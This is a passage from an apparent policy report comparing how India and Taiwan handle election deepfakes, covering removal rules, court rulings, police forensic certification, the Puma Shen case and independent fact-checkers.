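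Justice Neela Gokhale, who had disagreed with Patel in January, thought the challenge was premature because it rested on fears of misuse. In her view the unit merely identified false information, and a platform would lose its safe harbour only if the post also fell under one of the grounds in Article 19(2). Her reading would make the rule much less dangerous, but it would also leave the unit with little to do, since posts that fall under those grounds can already be unlawful. A platform deciding whether to keep a post the unit had marked as false still could not know how a court would later classify it, so it would probably delete the post anyway.

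The government can still publish corrections after the judgment, as the Press Information Bureau has done since 2019. The court removed only the legal risk for platforms that ignore them. The same limit would be useful for any state operator.

The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the Bombay judgment, so the fact-check rule remains void for now. Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal* reports that the court excused the government's 400-day delay. The solicitor general told the judges that the government did not intend to suppress humour or satire. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that online misinformation could be dangerous and that any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. The court plans to set out its own principles, which could revive some version of the unit.

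### Section 79 and the Sahyog portal

The fact-check unit was only one of the government's ways to influence what platforms host. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets it block content on listed grounds such as national security and public order, but requires a committee to consider the request and the reasons to be put in writing. Section 79(3)(b) is much looser. It withdraws a platform's safe harbour if the platform fails to remove material after the government notifies it that someone is using the material for an unlawful act. Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules sets out how officials give that notice.

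Since October 2024 officials have sent many of these notices through Sahyog, a portal run by the home ministry's cybercrime centre. According to The Wire's *Supreme Court stays HC proceedings challenging legality of Sahyog portal*, records that the Indian Express obtained under the right to information law show more than 2,300 blocking orders to 19 platforms in the portal's first year. The Wire also says the home ministry's manuals for the portal make it easy to delete content in bulk without much thought.

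According to Gupta, in *X Corp vs Sahyog Portal*, the social media company X reported a far larger number to the Karnataka High Court, 29,118 government removal requests received between January and June 2025. The two figures measure different things, since X's total is not confined to Sahyog and one order can list many links. Neither shows how many requests concerned elections or synthetic media.

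X had sued in March 2025, arguing that officials were using Section 79 to avoid the blocking procedure in Section 69A and its safeguards, as JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) recounts. X relied on *Shreya Singhal*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A largely because of those safeguards. Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the petition in September 2025. He held that the 2015 decision concerned an older set of rules and could not simply be applied to the current ones, and that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the freedom of speech that the constitution gives to citizens. X appealed.

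The government has since told the Supreme Court that the Bombay and Karnataka rulings contradict each other. The Tech Trace's *Edition 34* points out that they concern different clauses. The Bombay case was about what users may not post, and the Karnataka case was about how platforms must remove unlawful posts once an official or a court tells them to. Both rulings can therefore stand, with the odd result that a police officer may put a platform's safe harbour at risk by calling a claim about the government defamatory, but a government unit may not do so by calling the same claim false.

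The government tightened the procedure while X's appeal was pending. Digital India, a government programme, said the amendments, in force since 15 November 2025, were meant to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Only senior officials may now send notices, which for the police means a deputy inspector general or above. Each notice must give its legal basis and identify the material, and a more senior official reviews the notices every month. These checks probably prevent some careless orders. But the officials who send and review the notices all work for the government, and the person who posted the material has no say before it is removed.

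A general ruling on these powers is some way off, and orders under them continue. On 22 July the Supreme Court of India froze four High Court cases about the powers, including X's appeal and a new petition by Kamra (*Union of India v. DigiPub News India Foundation*, 2026). On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned Kamra's petition indefinitely (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

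### The Election Commission's orders to parties

The Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, has addressed its AI orders mainly to political parties. On 6 May 2024, midway through the general election, it told parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning of them and to warn whoever in the party was responsible. In January 2025, before the Delhi election, it asked parties to label synthetic campaign material.

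An order issued in October 2025, before the Bihar state election, required the label to cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, or the first 10% of an audio clip. Parties also had to name whoever was responsible for the material, keep records of what they had made with AI, and avoid deceptive imitations of people who had not consented.

For the 2026 state elections, the commission again called on parties, candidates and leading campaigners to use "prominent labelling". The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* quotes "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" and "Synthetic Content" as acceptable notations.

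These orders are sensible for material that a party admits making. They are much weaker when a party insists a clip is genuine, because the commission set up no way to examine it. The three hours begin when someone, quite possibly a rival, draws the party's attention to the clip. The orders don't cover anonymous pages that support a party unless someone can prove the connection.

### The February 2026 rules

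MeitY gave platforms their own AI duties when it amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026) sets them out. The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", which covers more than AI output. It includes any sound or image created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as genuine.

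Routine editing is exempt only if it does not materially change the meaning. Cutting the word "not" out of a real speech would bring the clip under the rules, even if the editor used no AI. The definition would not cover a real clip with a false caption, because nobody has altered the recording. It does not cover text either.

Companies that offer tools for making such material must try to block some kinds of it, including sexual images of people who did not consent, forged documents, and false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, an official FAQ, gives invented footage of election violence as an example. Everything else needs a clear label or, for audio, a spoken notice before the clip. The tool must also embed permanent provenance data, where technically feasible, and must not let users remove it.

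Before an upload goes live, large social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer, and label the upload if it is. That amounts to examining everything people post in a country where about 1 billion people are online (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*). A detector's flags are least reliable in this kind of blanket scanning, and some real recordings of candidates would be wrongly labelled as synthetic.

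The amendments also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints.

| What starts the clock | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, a morphed image or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Another request to remove content that the rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
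| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The shortest limit, two hours, matters most to a candidate. If the clip of Mara Venn had surfaced during an Indian campaign, she could have complained of impersonation herself, without involving any official, and expected a response within that time. A waiter whose genuine recording the platform had removed would have to make an ordinary complaint. The platform could take seven days to answer, and by then the vote would be over.

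The rules on liability also favour removal. According to MeitY's answers, a platform keeps its safe harbour when it takes material down with automated tools, but breaches its duties if it knowingly fails to act on unlawful synthetic media. The threat may be weaker than it sounds, because a parliamentary committee found that no platform had ever lost its safe harbour over late compliance, according to ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* page.

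The three-hour limit drew the most criticism. Akash Karmakar, a partner at the law firm Panag & Babu, told Reuters that it was "practically impossible" to meet and left no room for judgment. The limit was not in the earlier draft, and MediaNama, an Indian technology policy outlet, filed an information request to find out whether the ministry had consulted anyone about it.

The government gave platforms time to build labelling technology before it applied the rules strictly, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech*. By April, MeitY was proposing a tougher requirement that labels stay visible for the whole length of a video. Consultation on the proposal ran until 7 May, according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY proposes stricter disclosure rules for AI generated content* (2026), so it came too late for the spring's elections.

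### The state elections of early 2026

Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu elected their state assemblies in spring 2026. Through keyword searches of social media, The Quint's fact-checking team, WebQoof, found at least 19 AI-generated videos from January to April that related to these elections. Neither the people who posted the videos nor the platforms had labelled any of them as AI-generated. Official accounts of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, had posted some of them, as had accounts of the opposition Congress party and the DMK, a regional party in Tamil Nadu.

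The finding shows that unlabelled AI videos were easy to find, even on official accounts, but not how common they were. The Quint doesn't report how many labelled videos existed or how many posts it checked. The period it studied also began seven weeks before the February rules took effect, and the rest fell within the platforms' grace period.

Some of the 19 may not have needed a label under the IT Rules at all. One showed Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu competing in the Kerala election, which few viewers would mistake for a real event. The Election Commission's order applies more broadly, to any synthetic material that a party shares in its campaign. The Quint therefore considers an unlabelled BJP reel celebrating a heritage site in Assam a breach of the order, even though the reel appeared to mislead nobody. At the time of the analysis, it was unclear whether the commission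 would act against any of the parties.

A few clips did raise a question of authenticity. After the commission announced that it would send 240,000 paramilitary police to West Bengal, Instagram pages mixed footage they said showed police convoys with a manipulated clip of Mamata Banerjee, the state's chief minister. In the clip she seems to tell an official that "the situation is going out of hand". The deployment was real, which made the clip more believable. The Quint called the clip AI-manipulated, but its article doesn't mention any official verdict.

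### Videos made by the parties

The best-known disputes over party videos were about insult and incitement. In September 2025 the Bihar branch of Congress posted an AI video in which Prime Minister Narendra Modi dreams that his mother, who died in 2022, scolds him about his politics. The scene was plainly imaginary. Delhi police opened a criminal case after a complaint from a BJP member. On 17 September, a week after the video appeared, the Patna High Court ordered its removal in an interim ruling.

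That same month, the Assam branch of the BJP published an AI video depicting the state under Muslim domination if the party lost power. In October the Supreme Court asked the party and X to respond to a petition against the video, but did not order its immediate removal. In February 2026 the branch posted another AI video, showing the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. The party deleted it after an outcry. When opponents asked the Supreme Court for a criminal investigation of Sarma, the judges declined to hear the case and told them to go to the High Court in Assam.

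The opposition's video was milder than the ruling party's two, yet it brought a police case and a removal order within days. The ruling party faced slower proceedings and withdrew the second of its videos itself. Three videos are too few to prove bias, though the pattern will worry anyone who fears political capture. The cases went to different courts and raised different legal questions. A court can protect a dead woman's dignity fairly quickly, whereas a prosecution for hate speech needs an investigation.

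A detector would not have helped in any of these cases, because both parties had published the videos on their own accounts and nobody thought the scenes were real. The judges had to decide whether the videos were lawful, which detection cannot settle. An AI label would also have made very little difference, since voters in Assam could understand what the shooting video meant without one.

### Who checks a clip, and who can appeal

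The government's system is mainly for ordering removals. An official who sends a notice must name the law and the material, but doesn't have to attach a forensic report or publish a finding. The rules require only the platforms to examine content, and the platforms choose their own tools and don't have to explain the results to the public. Police laboratories can examine clips in criminal cases, but their reports go to investigators rather than voters.

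The government has detection software in development. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (IANS, 2026) reports that an official statement of 6 August 2026 named two tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, alongside the Sahyog portal. Both tools came from research projects at public universities that the government's IndiaAI programme selected for funding. The February rules give neither tool a role, and candidates have no right to have a clip tested with them. Journalists and fact-checkers publish the verdicts that voters see but cannot order removals. They sometimes get help from the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which operates outside the state.

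Someone whose post disappears can complain to the platform, then appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, and then petition a High Court. The central government appoints the committee's members, and the committee aims to decide within 30 days. This process is reasonable for most disputes but too slow to be much use in the last week of a campaign. It is also hard for the post's author to start, because the official's notice goes to the platform rather than the author. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes officials forcing platforms such as Meta and X to remove posts with little transparency or legal recourse for the people who wrote them.

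Platforms are better placed than users to resist, because they receive the notices and can afford lawyers. They have had little success so far. X lost in Karnataka, and by August 2026 it was also before the Gujarat High Court over a direction to join Sahyog, LiveLaw reports.

Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the ministry may require platforms to follow its advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. That would let the ministry change what platforms must remove or label mid-campaign by issuing a guideline instead of a formal rule.

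## Taiwan: police forensic reports and the two-day removal rule

In May 2023, eight months before a presidential and legislative election, Taiwan's legislature amended the election laws to deal with deepfakes. Under Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act, a platform must remove a deepfake of a candidate within two days, but only after the police have certified the clip as fake and the candidate has asked for its removal. In India, by contrast, an official can start a three-hour removal deadline without showing that anyone has examined the clip.

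A December 2022 draft would have let the police ask platforms for takedowns themselves, according to the Taiwanese news site LTN. The final text leaves that request to the person whose face or voice is in the clip.

### From application to removal

Under the current text of the act, *公職人員選舉罷免法* (2026), the procedure starts with an application to the police. Candidates, prospective candidates, officials facing a recall vote and the people leading recalls may apply, but only about clips of themselves on television, radio or the internet. The applicant fills in a form and pays a fee. Applications open on the day the authorities give official notice of the election, or declare a recall valid, and close the day before the vote.

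The police then decide whether the clip is a deepfake. The act defines one as a false portrayal of the person's words or actions, made by computer synthesis or other technical means, that could lead others to believe it is real. A forensic laboratory's software may find traces of a voice generator, but the laboratory can't fully determine whether listeners would believe the clip, because that also depends on the caption, any joke in it and the audience. "Other technical means" might cover a real speech with a word cut out, but probably not an unaltered clip with a false caption.

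If the police certify the clip as a deepfake, the applicant sends the report and a written request to the broadcaster or platform, with a copy to the election commission responsible for the contest. A broadcaster must then stop airing the clip. A platform must remove it or restrict access to it within two days of receiving the request. Companies that miss the deadline are fined between NT$200,000 and NT$10 million (very roughly US$6,000 to US$300,000), and the fines can repeat until they comply. Broadcasters and platforms must also keep the clip, the details of anyone who paid to place it and the usage logs for six months, or longer if someone sues.

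The police examine the clip, the candidate decides whether to act on their verdict, the platform removes the clip and the Central Election Commission (CEC) imposes the fines. Under Article 51-3, no official can force the removal of a clip if the candidate it targets doesn't want to act. The weak point is the treatment of the person who posted the clip. The article doesn't require anyone to notify that person or publish the police report, and it provides no appeal. The stored records would help in a lawsuit, but in practice the case would end after the vote.

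Only the person in the clip can use the procedure, too. If Mara Venn's restaurant recording were genuine, neither the waiter nor her opponent could ask the Taiwanese police to confirm it, and Venn could decline to apply and go on calling it fake. If it were fake, and she applied on Friday morning and had a report by evening, the platform could still lawfully leave the clip up until Sunday, the day of the vote.

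### Three years without a request

Nobody used the procedure for three years. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) reports that the CEC had received no requests as of May 2026, which the commission confirmed after Lin pressed its open data advisory group for the figure. Every applicant must send the commission a copy, so the count is unlikely to have missed many. The period included the January 2024 elections and a wave of recall votes in 2025, and AI-made political content was common in Taiwan throughout.

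Lin blames the law's design. It protects only people in a contest, so a minister who isn't running cannot apply. It also protects them only after the official election notice, which typically comes 40 to 120 days before the vote. A fabricated recording that seemed to incriminate Ko Wen-je, the presidential candidate of the Taiwan People's Party, spread in August 2023, before the notice. Influence operations from China, which Lin regards as the main threat, run all year.

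The act's vague definition is also a problem because it doesn't say how convincing a portrayal must be to count. The police, rather than a court, therefore have to distinguish deception from satire, and a candidate cannot predict their decision before paying for the forensic report.

The police cannot always determine whether a video is fake. In 2023 a video appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then the vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. The police said they could not conclusively establish that the video was inauthentic, and without that finding the removal rule does not apply. A video like this could also be a cheapfake that uses real footage of someone else, which a detector would not flag. The police were right not to certify the video as fake on the evidence they had, even though this left Cheng without a remedy under the rule.

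Candidates may also have stayed away because the state was already giving them verdicts without an application. Taipei Times' *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam* reports that in 2023 the Ministry of Justice's Investigation Bureau declared a clip of Lai Ching-te, then vice president and the ruling party's presidential candidate, to be a deepfake. In the clip Lai seemed to say that the opposition parties represented mainstream opinion. Chien reported in *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert* that prosecutors were investigating an AI imitation of Ko's voice before the same election. A public statement from an investigating agency requires nothing from a candidate and reaches voters directly, whereas a forensic certificate goes to the applicant. Lin proposes reforming the act, but a wider window alone would not have made the certificate more attractive than the press statement.

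### Preparing for November 2026

Taiwan held local elections on 28 November 2026, with 19,100 candidates for offices from city mayor to village chief. The authorities had prepared two ways of dealing with deepfakes.

The first ran through prosecutors. On 3 June the Supreme Prosecutors Office told every district office to set up a centre for major disinformation cases. The centres can publish clarifications, notify platforms to remove material, or ask the Criminal Investigation Bureau, the national police's detective branch, to have a website's domain name disabled, according to Central News Agency's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026). Washinmura's *Taipei District Prosecutors Office Establishes National Deepfake Disinformation Processing Center* (2026) reports that Taipei's prosecutors opened a centre for cases of national importance the next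 day, with a direct line to the two bureaus that examine clips.

The prosecutors' procedure brought back some of what the legislature had left out in 2023, since officials could again approach platforms without waiting for a candidate. Their notices carry less force because the fines for missing the two-day deadline apply only to requests from the person in the clip, backed by a police report. The Supreme Prosecutors Office described candidates as mainly responsible for getting such clips removed, and told officers to advise them to pay for an examination and use the CEC's request form.

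Following that advice was difficult. In September, Chen Su-yueh, a legislator running for Changhua county magistrate for the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), found that someone had paid to advertise fake clips of her on Facebook and Threads. *影／陳素月競選團隊遏止AI深偽抹黑 公布檢舉專線捍衛民主* (林, 2026) reports that her campaign team then held a press conference, joined by four lawyers. The team showed its comparison of the material and a police receipt for its complaint, and said it had written to the platforms demanding removal within two days.

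A receipt shows only that the police have opened a case. The two-day limit depends on a forensic report, which the campaign did not say it had. Three weeks later, Lin wrote that nobody had reported an election deepfake through the official mechanism. Either the platforms received letters they could lawfully ignore, or the requests never entered the official count.

The other route was a reporting website that the Ministry of Digital Affairs built for candidates. The site replaced the candidate's letter to the platform, but candidates still had to get a police report first. They verified their identity and uploaded the report, and the ministry checked the submission, forwarded the removal request and informed the CEC. The ministry set up direct channels to Meta, Google, LINE (Taiwan's main messaging app) and TikTok.

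### The fake recordings of Puma Shen

Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, used the site twice in a week. Shen co-founded Kuma Academy, which trains civilians for emergencies and war. Around midnight on 30 October, social media users began sharing what they called a leaked private recording, in which a voice like Shen's says that trips to the United States are really about business and that the money for training and equipment includes kickbacks. 三立新聞網's *深偽音檔抹黑沈伯洋！劉世芳喊話送警方鑑識系統* (2026) reports that Interior Minister Liu Shyh-fang responded the same day by urging candidates to send such clips to the police.

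Shen's campaign filed a report about a Threads post that day, and Threads, which Meta owns, removed it on 31 October. Another fake recording of Shen then appeared on Facebook Reels. 三立新聞網's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026) includes the campaign's precise account of how it dealt with that recording.

| Step | Threads post, 30 October | Facebook Reels video, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Clip appears | Around 00:30 | No time published |
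| Police examine it | Finished the same day | No time published, but finished before 11:43 |
| Campaign files with the digital ministry | 30 October | 11:43 |
| Ministry finishes its check | No time published | Within 3 minutes |
| Meta removes the clip | 31 October | 12:56 |

The campaign announced that the process had taken 73 minutes, counted from filing to removal. Meta took about 70 of those minutes. The 73 minutes do not include the police examination, and neither the campaign nor the police have published how long that took for the November clip.

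*散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年* (詹, 2026) reports that the man later charged over the October clip posted it on Threads at about 00:30 on 30 October. If this was the post the campaign reported that day, the police produced their report less than 24 hours after he posted it. The post stayed up until some time on 31 October, so it was online for between one and two days. That is a better guide to how long voters are exposed to a fake than the 73 minutes.

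The three-minute check was long enough to confirm who was applying and that the police report matched the link, but too short to re-examine the recording. So the whole system depends on the police verdict. If a report were wrong, the ministry and Meta probably wouldn't catch the mistake in the time they took, and the person who posted the clip would first learn of the case when it was removed.

Even with a day for the police, the result is good. A spokesman for Shen's campaign said the old fear was that the vote would be over before the paperwork was done. If Venn's Thursday clip were a fake on Facebook, it might be gone by Saturday. The campaign's praise is somewhat less credible because Shen's party controls the ministry that built the site, but Meta could have contradicted the filing and removal times.

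Shen's case is also the easiest kind, because a candidate for mayor of the capital has a press office, lawyers and a national audience, and Meta had strong reasons to act quickly in the most closely watched race in the country. There is no comparable timeline for a village chief. Labels may also miss private messages. The digital ministry has been pressing platforms to label AI-made images and video, but Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026) reports that on LINE the labels will at first cover only advertisements and other public content, because chats are private. Venn's clip started in messaging groups, so it might never carry a label there.

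### What the police counted

On 3 December the Interior Ministry published its totals for the election. The police had taken on 316 cases of election disinformation and referred 188 of them, involving 249 people, to prosecutors. They had also found 21 deepfakes, 13 of which fell under the election law (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*).

News coverage had made deepfakes look more common than they were. On 11 November a 三立新聞網 headline, *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026), linked 219 cases to AI deepfakes of candidates. Only 21 deepfakes had been counted three weeks later, so the 219 must have covered all kinds of disinformation.

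The Criminal Investigation Bureau gives a more detailed breakdown for 1 January to 16 November. Police recorded 251 cases in that period, up from 173 in all of 2022, when Taiwan last elected these offices. The monthly number rose from 39 in September to 62 in October. Village chief contests produced 78 cases and city council races in the six largest municipalities produced 59, while mayoral races in those municipalities produced only 14, according to Newtalk's *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026). About a third of the material was offline, mostly items such as anonymous leaflets. The typical victim was therefore a neighbourhood politician, for whom the examination fee and the forms matter much more than they did for Shen.

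In 2022 the police referred 88% of their cases to prosecutors, and in 2026 they referred about 60%. The ministry did not explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases were still open, which would account for part of it, and officers may also have opened more cases that did not warrant referral.

The totals are not enough to judge how well the forensic system worked. Nobody has published how many clips candidates submitted, how many the police judged genuine or undetermined, how long the examinations took, or how often a second examiner would have disagreed. It is also unclear whether the 13 cases under the election law involved removal requests, prosecutions or both. The count of 21 confirmed fakes can't be used to measure mistakes, because it would include any genuine clip that the police wrongly certified as fake.

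### The plan to extend compulsory removal

The head of the National Police Agency pointed out that the removal rule covers deepfaked audio and video but not text or still pictures. For everything else, officials depend on the platforms' own policies. The Interior Ministry said it would study compulsory removal and identity verification with other agencies and the platforms, and review the election law and the law on political parties, according to 三立新聞網's *九合一選戰假訊息及深偽影音頻傳 內政部：將研議強制下架機制* (2026).

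In October a mock film poster circulated showing Chiang Wan-an, Taipei's mayor from the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), as a gunman eliminating his opponents. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew 2026) reports that Chiang's campaign filed a police report and said publicly that it had not made the image. The harm came from the suggestion that Chiang's own team had produced it. A forensic report on whether AI had made the poster would not have settled whether his team was responsible, and the removal rule could not have helped because it covers only audio and video.

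But extending the rule to all disinformation would change what the police certify. They now examine a file and say whether someone fabricated it, but for a written claim they would have to say whether it is true. The Bombay High Court refused to let India's government exercise that power over claims about itself. The Criminal Investigation Bureau's list of common types of disinformation includes distorting the record of local governments. Criticism of a mayor's bus service could fall into that category, and the mayor may belong to the party in power.

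A narrower extension would cause fewer problems. The legislature could add still images that show a candidate doing something that never happened, while still requiring the forensic report and leaving the request to the candidate. It could also open the window earlier in the year. None of these changes would require the police to judge a political argument.

### A satirist, a reposter and a lawmaker's objections

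The most serious dispute about misuse arose outside Article 51-3. On 24 July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a former KMT official who makes satirical videos, published a video about a scandal over contaminated cooking oil. In it, the carcinogen benzopyrene introduces itself in a voice nearly indistinguishable from President Lai's. The video promoted a KMT protest planned for the next day.

Wei says that police officers came to his home within two days and asked whether the video was his and whether he would delete it. The National Police Agency says the officers were only establishing the facts and did not ask him to remove it. The Criminal Investigation Bureau analysed the narration and found that it had features typical of AI-generated audio. The Interior Ministry said the video might amount to forgery, defamation and a breach of the personal data law. The KMT accused the government of selective enforcement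 and attempted censorship. Lin reports that the video was still online as of October.

Outsiders cannot tell whose account of the visit is right without a recording or written record, but the visit is troubling either way. A police officer who comes to someone's door two days after they joke about the president strongly implies that the joke was a mistake, whatever the officer says. Lai was not a candidate in the local elections, so Article 51-3 could not apply, and no listener would believe that the president had confessed to being a chemical. The bureau's finding was probably correct but irrelevant, since Wei's joke depended on the imitation.

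The Presidential Office argued that the law protects parody but not the unauthorised use of someone's voice. Each claim is defensible separately, but together they would let a human impressionist mock the president while exposing anyone who used software for the same joke to legal risk. A law professor at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University proposed a better rule a few days after the video appeared. 中央社's *AI深偽政治宣傳恐危害民主 學者籲建立揭露管理機制* (2026) reports that it would require anyone who imitates another person's voice or image in political content to label it as AI-made, and would reserve clearer penalties for fakes deliberately passed off as genuine. Wei's video could have stayed up with a label, and the fake Shen recording would still have been an offence. A court would have to consider that even a labelling duty restricts speech. Nobody has yet challenged Article 51-3 in Taiwan's constitutional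 court, but a federal judge in the United States has blocked two comparable laws in California.

The man who posted the October recording of Shen faces a criminal trial. Prosecutors in Taoyuan, a city near Taipei, say he saw the clip on a Facebook page, downloaded it and put it on Threads within about half an hour without checking it. They have not identified who made it. Investigators arrested him and seized his phone. Prosecutors asked a court to hold him in custody, but it released him on bail of NT$100,000 and barred him from leaving the country. On 19 November, nine days before the vote, prosecutors charged him with spreading a deepfake to stop a candidate from being elected. They are seeking a year in prison, and the maximum is seven years.

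The prosecutors have a serious argument. The clip, captioned as a suspected private recording of Shen, accused a candidate of corruption a month before polling day and spread quickly. But the offence requires an intention to affect the result, and much of the prosecutors' published reasoning concerns the man's failure to check the clip. A court will have to decide whether posting something unverified is enough. In Changhua, Chen's lawyers had told voters that the heavy penalties were aimed at the people who make and pay for fakes. Voters cannot examine a leaked recording themselves, and may now decide not to risk sharing a genuine one.

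Hsu Hsin-ying, a KMT legislator who was running for Hsinchu county magistrate, had raised related worries in a committee hearing on 16 July. The Interior Ministry had told local police departments to set up disinformation squads. According to *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞 徐欣瑩憂恐動搖年底選舉* (李, 2026), Hsu asked how an ordinary officer could decide within hours what judges take months to decide, and warned that the police could become a tool for suppressing one side's opponents. She wanted the ministry to set specific, politically neutral rules for declaring something false before an investigation ends.

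Hsu also objected that only the Criminal Investigation Bureau had detection software. If a hundred cases arrived in one day of the final week, she said, the bureau would face a backlog and local stations could do nothing. That backlog does not seem to have occurred, to judge by the 21 deepfakes that police found in the whole campaign. Her remedies also conflict, because giving every station the software would put detection scores in front of the same officers she didn't trust to judge speech. A single laboratory can at least apply the same method to a fake of a mayor and a fake of a village chief. A better way to prevent a backlog would be to let one or two university laboratories issue reports as well, which would also give candidates who distrust the police an alternative.

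### Bias or targeting

Hsu's fear of double standards is hard to test against the best-known cases of 2026. Chen, Shen and Lai all belong to the DPP, which controls the ministries in charge of the police, the prosecutors and the reporting site. The government therefore spent most of its visible effort on protecting its own party's politicians. But a neutral government would have done the same if most of the fakes had targeted the DPP.

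Some evidence suggests that they did. Taiwan's cabinet said after the vote that Chinese state media had tried to influence it, and foreign news organisations reported that China-linked accounts had used AI images against Taiwanese candidates. Beijing is hostile to the DPP and on better terms with the KMT. But the evidence is limited. Police said that senders hide behind private networks and that the origin of most disinformation is hard to establish. Some of the fakes, including the one Wei's critics took seriously, came openly from people in Taiwanese politics.

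Some cases also don't fit a simple story of bias toward the DPP. Prosecutors investigated the fake recording of Ko, who was running against the DPP in 2024. Police refused to certify the hotel video of Cheng as fake, even though he was a DPP vice premier who would obviously have benefited from that finding.

A useful test for police bias would compare the success rates of similar applications from each party and the hours each party waited. Counting verdicts by party would not be enough. Suppose that 30 fakes target the DPP and 10 target the KMT, and the police certify 90% of each. The DPP gets 27 of the 36 favorable verdicts, or 75%, without any bias. If the police instead certify 5 of the KMT's 10, the DPP's share rises only to 84%, although the KMT's success rate has fallen from 90% to 50%.

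Even those rates could mislead. A party that distrusts the police may not apply, and a candidate with an embarrassing genuine recording may apply in the hope of a mistake. With only 21 deepfakes, chance could also produce a lopsided result. But the small number makes it practical for an outside laboratory to re-examine every file that candidates submitted, including those the police declined to certify, without being told whose clip it was or what the police had concluded. If the police had been stricter with one party, the laboratory's disagreements with them would fall mainly on that party's files.

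That check would miss decisions that never involved an application, such as the visit to Wei. For those, the question is whether police also visited the makers of AI parodies of opposition politicians within two days. The published figures sort cases by month, office and platform, but not by the party of the person targeted or of the suspect. The police could add both, along with a log of every home visit over a political video and the name of the official who ordered each visit.

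## Taiwan: fact-checkers outside the state

Many of the fact-checking verdicts that reach Taiwanese voters come from four organisations outside the government: the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Cofacts, MyGoPen and Fact Link. They cannot remove content, but they can examine any clip at any time of year, whether or not the person in it is a candidate or wants a verdict.

### Professionals and volunteers

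The Taiwan FactCheck Center, which opened in 2018, works like a small newsroom and names the reporters and editor on its checks. Its check of the 27-second clip in which Lai Ching-te seemed to praise the opposition parties went further than the Investigation Bureau's statement by showing readers how the maker had produced the clip. The Center's reporters found livestreams from 16 November 2023 in which Lai had said the opposite, and worked out that the maker had cut the word "not". They listed splices at 11, 17 and 22 seconds and six places where Lai's lips did not match the words. Hsu Chih-chung, a statistician at National Cheng Kung University, also examined the clip with software Hsu had developed. Readers could check everything except Hsu's result by playing the two videos side by side.

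A foundation runs the Center, whose stated policy is to refuse money from governments, parties and politicians. It therefore depends on other donors and on technology companies. The Center's media-literacy site, 台灣事實查核學苑, lists Google.org, Google's grant-making arm, among its partners. The Center and MyGoPen have also rated posts for Meta through the same paid programme that VERA Files works for in the Philippines. To get the certification Meta requires, fact-checkers must disclose who funds them, which lets outsiders look for favouritism but doesn't prevent it.

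Cofacts relies on volunteers to answer suspicious messages from LINE. Users forward a message to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a public database for similar messages and returns any replies volunteers have written. If there are none, the user can submit the message for someone to answer. The chatbot can therefore receive clips from private chats that platform labels don't cover. If Mara Venn's recording were spreading in LINE groups, any member could send it to the chatbot on Friday morning.

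Anyone can write a reply on Cofacts, so the quality varies. One entry concerns a December 2023 video that accused Lai of being a former police informant. The volunteer who marked it as misinformation relied on a statement from the Investigation Bureau, which had traced the uploader to an internet address in mainland China. The verdict was probably right, but voters who distrusted the government were getting the government's finding second-hand.

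Other replies are weaker. Under another video on Cofacts, one volunteer wrote that a program had replaced people's hands and feet, and cited a phone company's general article about deepfakes. The only other reply was a string of random letters. A volunteer called Asdfgh said a different clip was a composite but filed the finding under "personal perspective", again citing a general article. Both volunteers may be right, but their replies give a stranger no good reason to believe them.

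MyGoPen publishes checks on its own site and has also worked with TikTok. In September 2026 it advised the company on a two-week campaign against rumours that featured a quiz and four popular creators, according to 黃 (2026), in *TikTok推動數位素養教育 邀請創作者示範如何破解網路謠言*. The campaign gave MyGoPen useful publicity by sending users to its site to check claims, but it also tied MyGoPen to a company that hosts videos it may have to call fake. Readers should know about this relationship when they read its verdicts on TikTok videos, although it doesn't show that MyGoPen has gone easy on TikTok.

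Fact Link is run by people with long experience of fact-checking. TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan's Democracy* introduces its founder, Summer Chen, and its director of investigations, Mary Ma. Ma is also credited on a 2024 Taiwan FactCheck Center check about Chinese social media accounts that were mass-producing deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians. It is unclear who funds Fact Link or Cofacts, although volunteers keep Cofacts' costs down.

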